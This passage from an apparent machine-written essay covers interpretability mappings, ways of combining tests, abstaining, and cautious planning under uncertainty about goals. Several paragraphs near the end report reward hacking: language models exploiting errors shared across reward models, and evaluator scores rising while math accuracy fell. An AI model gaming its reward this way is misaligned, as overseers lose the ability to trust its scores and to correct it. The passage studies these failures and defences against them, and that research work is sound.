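Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use interventions to test mappings that are much more flexible than a table of states. In a framework called causal abstraction, they test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For instance, an algorithm that adds 27 and 64 carries a one from the right-hand column and gets 91. If researchers replace that carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11, the algorithm returns 81. A network that implements this algorithm should also return 81 when they replace the corresponding part of its internal activity with the activity from 18 + 11.

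To find that part, researchers train an alignment map, which rewrites the network's activations as a new set of variables. They run the network on both sums, replace one of the new variables in the first run with its value from the second, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

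Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network under these replacements, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of the activations in each layer produces each possible output.
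- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, different inputs produce different activations, and every answer has activations that produce it. If the map is unrestricted, we can therefore choose one that makes every replacement give the answer the algorithm requires. This resembles Newman's construction, but it reproduces the effects of interventions as well as relations.

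In the experiments, a solver found such maps even for networks that don't solve the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the two names and then chooses the recipient's name. Among the fully trained models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet nonlinear alignment maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random.

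Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test sentences, so the maps had some success beyond the data used to fit them. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. With linear maps, accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's ability more closely as training progressed.

The required output of every intervention is known, as it is with the hospital's drug, but this method uses those outputs to fit the map. The map also determines which change to the activations counts as replacing the carry, whereas giving the drug is the same event whichever mapping is being tested. The hospital has only six possible mappings, so results from two patients can rule out all but one, but a nonlinear map is flexible enough to fit thousands of outcomes. As with anchors, only interventions kept out of the fitting can test the map, and they should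 include cases unlike those used to fit it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm, since the map lets someone control the network's behavior. But they argue that this may explain very little, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, an algorithm proposed to explain how a child can tell whether two shapes differ in the same way as two faces should also work when arrows replace the faces. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models respond to unfamiliar versions of a task.

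This is the right standard for a translated goal, because the agent will need the mapping in states that nobody has tested. Geiger and colleagues suggest that linear maps may be a reasonable restriction, since they are more likely to find variables in a form the network can use, though they expect some systems to need other restrictions. Even if a map passes every intervention, its meaning may remain unclear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

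Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can create an apparent causal connection by combining two unrelated directions in a network's activity. One direction separates the inputs, for example by whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The other changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. Replacing the subject's gender through a map that links these directions changes the verb's number, although English has no such rule and the network doesn't normally follow one.

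Such a map provably exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs form groups that are tight enough and far enough apart. A related theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions. An alignment can therefore be the only one that fits and still describe the network incorrectly.

The carry in addition is a more troubling case, because researchers had seriously proposed that language models use it. Searches using rotations had not found it in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions produced the expected change in the answer much more reliably. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The corresponding directions were not at right angles for subject-verb agreement, a relation the model does use.

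The team then removed the two dimensions from the model's activity. If the model had relied on them to carry the one, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it still got 98.8% of the sums right. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these dimensions, even though changing them through the map can control its answer.

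## Combining the tests into a warning system

Each test so far can miss some wrong mappings and reject some right ones, so a user has to weigh several results together. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a right mapping passes the test divided by the probability that a wrong one does. After a pass,

new odds = old odds × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong).

As an illustration, suppose a mapping is equally likely to be right or wrong, and restarts agree for 95% of right mappings and 90% of wrong ones. Agreement multiplies the odds that the mapping is right by only 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, which raises the probability from 50% to 51.4%. If 95% of right mappings but only 10% of wrong ones pass a held-out test, then a pass, again starting from even odds, raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, a probability of 90.5%.

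When a mapping fails a test, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by the ratio of the failure rates instead. Disagreement between restarts halves the odds (0.05/0.10), so this check is more informative when it fails than when it passes. Failing the held-out test lowers even odds to 1 to 18.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses likelihood ratios, based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, to decide when a classifier should withhold its answer. Applied to mappings, the lemma means that among all rules that reject the same share of right mappings, a cutoff on the likelihood ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

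The rates are hard to find. Heng and Soh estimate theirs from examples that the classifier got right and wrong, and a user would need both correct and wrong past mappings. The rates may also not hold on new data. Yin and colleagues chose their agreement cutoff on COCO, where the earlier counts give it a ratio of about 7.5. The ratio is 0.35 on the three smaller datasets, where only one mapping had failed.

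### Repeating a check that shares a flaw

If one pass is worth 9.5, two are worth 9.5², or about 90, only if the tests are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the mapping is right, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak medical test eventually gives a clear diagnosis if the repetitions meet this condition.

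Restarts don't meet it, because every run uses the same distances and score. Held-out anchors may not either. They could all involve states like b in the hospital example, which the intended and reversed mappings treat alike. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, in which case every mapping passes every test. To keep the overall pass rates at 95% and 10%, let right mappings pass a sound test with probability p = 18/19 and wrong ones with probability q = 1/19. After k passes, the likelihood ratio is

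(0.05 + 0.95 pᵏ) / (0.05 + 0.95 qᵏ).

| Tests passed | Ratio if the tests are independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 857 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 6 billion | 12.1 |

The second pass raises the ratio, the third leaves it unchanged, and further passes lower it, to about 2.3 after 50 passes. Even a right mapping should sometimes fail a sound test, so a long perfect record suggests that the test is flawed.

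Gunn et al. (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In the data they used, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that in a badly run line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 line-ups is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

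Combining dependent tests correctly requires measuring the second test's pass rates among mappings that passed the first. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is worse at detecting the cases that the first missed. Similarly, a wrong mapping that has passed one set of anchors is more likely to pass a similar set.

Comparing the tests with each other won't reveal a flaw they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for AI judges that score the same responses. Each judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If we add any amount to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so we can't work out the size of the shared error from the scores.

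An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but one may not be enough, because its error cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Two measures with independent errors solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. The hospital could use a doctor's examination and the patient's later recovery, rather than two doctors reading the same chart.

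Heng and Soh's experiments also support combining different kinds of evidence. They scored an image classifier's answers by how far its top choice led the second, and by how close the image was to examples it had got right or wrong. Across seven image collections, the two scores had average errors of 5.67 and 5.89 separately and 5.01 together. Combining two distance-based scores gave 6.16, worse than the better of those two alone.

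### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, especially since their results help interpret later results. The rates in the next table are again illustrative. Rates after the first row apply only to mappings that passed the earlier tests, so the ratios from all rows can be multiplied.

| Test | Likely meaning of an alarm | Right mappings that pass | Wrong mappings that pass | Odds after a pass |
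|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts agree and no rival scores nearly as well | Tie or search failure | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 |
| The fitted mapping scores no better than one constrained by anchors | Objective mismatch or a false anchor | 90% | 40% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Held-out anchors at high-stakes states | Wrong partners where errors are costly | 95% | 10% | 23 to 1 |
| Interventions with known identity | Wrong effects of actions | 95% | 20% | 107 to 1 |

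**Ties and search failure.** Resolving a tie requires more information, such as an anchor. If the search failed, the remedy is more starts or a certified solver. Another remedy is to reuse a mapping that already works. Yin and colleagues' pooled fits on two small collections of detailed image descriptions failed, with errors of 0.36 and 0.31 on COCO test photographs. When they kept the mapping between the combined spaces that they had found on COCO and refitted only the links from each model to its own combined space, the errors fell to about 0.015.

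**Comparison with an anchored mapping.** The user fits a second mapping that must match some anchors and compares its score with that of the unconstrained mapping. If the anchored mapping scores better, the unconstrained search failed to find the best-scoring mapping. If the unconstrained mapping scores clearly better, as in the hospital example, either the objective gives a wrong mapping a better score than the correct one or an anchor is false.

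**Held-out anchors** must be new and placed where an error would do the most harm. At the rates in the table, failing this test would reduce the odds from 2.4 to 1 to about 1 to 8, however well the mapping fits.

**Intervention tests** come last because trying an action on patients can harm them, although records of past treatments may work instead. An alarm means either that the mapping predicts the wrong effects or that the action isn't the same in both models.

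Whether odds of 107 to 1 are high enough to act on depends on the stakes. If acting gains g when the mapping is right and loses l when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile on average only if the odds exceed l/g. These odds would justify risking a loss 100 times as large as the gain, but not a loss 1,000 times as large.

Some errors pass every test. People may misjudge both the anchors and the results of interventions in the same way, as with the theft hidden by a faked image. The error may also concern a rare state that no test covered, or a situation that arises only once the agent pursues its translated goal. If 0.5% of wrong mappings have errors like these, the combined ratio can't exceed 1/0.005 = 200, however many tests of the same kinds the user adds. A user who starts from even odds could then reach odds of at most 200 to 1, which are too low to justify risking a loss 1,000 times the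 gain.

### Abstaining and asking for labels

An agent whose mapping fails a test, or can't be tested, may still be able to act in some states. In selective prediction, a model can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Abstaining more often reduces coverage, but it lowers the risk only if the model abstains in cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

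*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that keeps every mapping consistent with its training data and answers only when they all give the same output. If the true mapping is among them, the answer must be correct. After training on 600 questions about US geography, the system fully translated 59% of 280 others into database queries and made no errors, although real language didn't fully satisfy the method's assumptions. *CHASE* (2026) trained a selector to abstain when a case is structurally ambiguous, as well as when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

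For a translated goal, the surviving mappings only have to give a state the same utility. In the hospital example, the intended and reversed mappings give different utilities only for a and c, so the agent should ask about one of those. Khani and colleagues needed only half as many labels when they asked about inputs that the earlier labels hadn't settled. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains why such questions are efficient. Whenever the candidates give different answers, the true answer eliminates at least one of them. If m mappings survive and one is right, the agent needs at most m − 1 answers.

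Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do when some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that, in general, the agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The need for help can fade if advice carries over between similar situations and the mentor's behavior belongs to a known, learnable class. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to earning high rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe. A mentor who misunderstands the new states can't provide this protection.

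### Planning cautiously with several utilities

If nobody can answer, the agent can choose a plan that is acceptable under every surviving mapping. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this approach for rewards that people write by hand. A designer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off grass, and tests the reward on maps without lava. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't mention. Instead of taking the written reward literally, the robot treats it as evidence about the true one:

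P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) P(w) / Z(w).

The vector w̃ holds the weights of the written reward, and w holds those of a candidate for the true reward. The vector φ̃ describes the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. Because the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect this behavior, so the evidence doesn't favor any weight over another. The robot therefore samples several candidate rewards and chooses the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest. In the experiments, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

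A cautious agent can treat the surviving mappings in the same way, since evidence from tested states may not settle how to map the untested ones. Suppose the intended and reversed mappings survive, the odds favor the intended one 9.5 to 1, and a patient is in state b. The agent can also ask a doctor which end of the scale is healthy, at a penalty of 1.

| Choice | Next state | Utility, intended mapping | Utility, reversed mapping | Worst case | Expected utility |
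|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | a | 10 | −10 | −10 | 8.1 |
| Keep the patient stable | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold treatment | c | −10 | 10 | −10 | −8.1 |
| Ask, then act | a or c | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking is best by both standards. It has the highest expected utility as long as the act of asking lowers utility by less than 1.9. If nobody can answer, the worst-case rule favors keeping the patient stable, while maximizing expected utility favors giving the drug. The worst-case rule does not depend on the odds, so it would lead to the same choice at a million to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback, noting that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

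*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards written for several environments and plans for the average of the likely true rewards. It assumes that the written rewards are independent given the true reward, so it multiplies the evidence from each environment. If the designer repeated a mistake in every environment, the result would be too confident. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If the two hospital utilities are equally likely, they average 0 in every state, and the agent would be indifferent between curing patients and making them worse.

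### When the set omits the intended mapping

Caution over a set of mappings offers little protection if the intended one isn't in it. Suppose the hospital keeps only the two best-fitting mappings, the reversed one and the runner-up. They give these utilities:

| New state | Reversed mapping | Runner-up | Worst case | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
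| c | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

A cautious agent with a healthy patient in state a would withhold treatment so that the patient moves to b. This is an improvement of at least 10 under both mappings, so the agent would have no reason to abstain or ask. The guarantee from Khani and colleagues assumes that the true mapping is in the family. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

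Anchors can sometimes reveal the omission. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should conclude that its set of goals is inadequate if a person's guidance is unlikely under every goal in the set. In the hospital, the anchors A–a and C–c each contradict both mappings, so either mapping could be right only if both anchors were wrong. If records are wrong 5% of the time, independently, the probability of that is 1 in 400. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) suggests learning less from guidance that the robot can't explain, but notes that this doesn't identify what is missing.

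The hospital could also widen the set of mappings, but this would make the agent more cautious. With all six mappings, every state has a worst case of −10, so the worst-case rule can't rank them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend comparing each plan with a reference point, such as the current state. Any move could then be 20 worse, so the agent would leave every patient as they are, including those who are severely ill. Handing such cases to a doctor would be a better default.

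Adding more mappings fitted to the same distances may not help, because they can share an error. Research on reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, has found this problem repeatedly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging n unbiased reward models closes the gap to the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, but averaging can't correct shared mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better together than ones that differed only in later training, but language models still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), scores from a group of evaluators kept rising while the model's accuracy on math problems fell.

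Searching through more plans makes shared errors more dangerous, because the agent picks whichever plan benefits most from them. Afrin and Shihab show that if the error in the average score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of K plans is overrated on average by at most σ√(2 ln K). This limit is 2.1σ for ten plans and 5.3σ for a million.

An agent can reduce this risk by staying close to behavior that people already accept. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the written one under a reference policy. For a new policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits, they prove that

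true improvement ≥ r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average written reward, and χ² measures how far its behavior departs from the reference policy's. Both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. With m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if r is 0.8, but −0.2 if r is 0.6. This method also depends on the true reward being in the set. If the reference policy visits the three hospital states equally often, the reversed utility has a correlation of −1 with the intended one. The hospital would therefore need to estimate r from patients whose condition it already knows.
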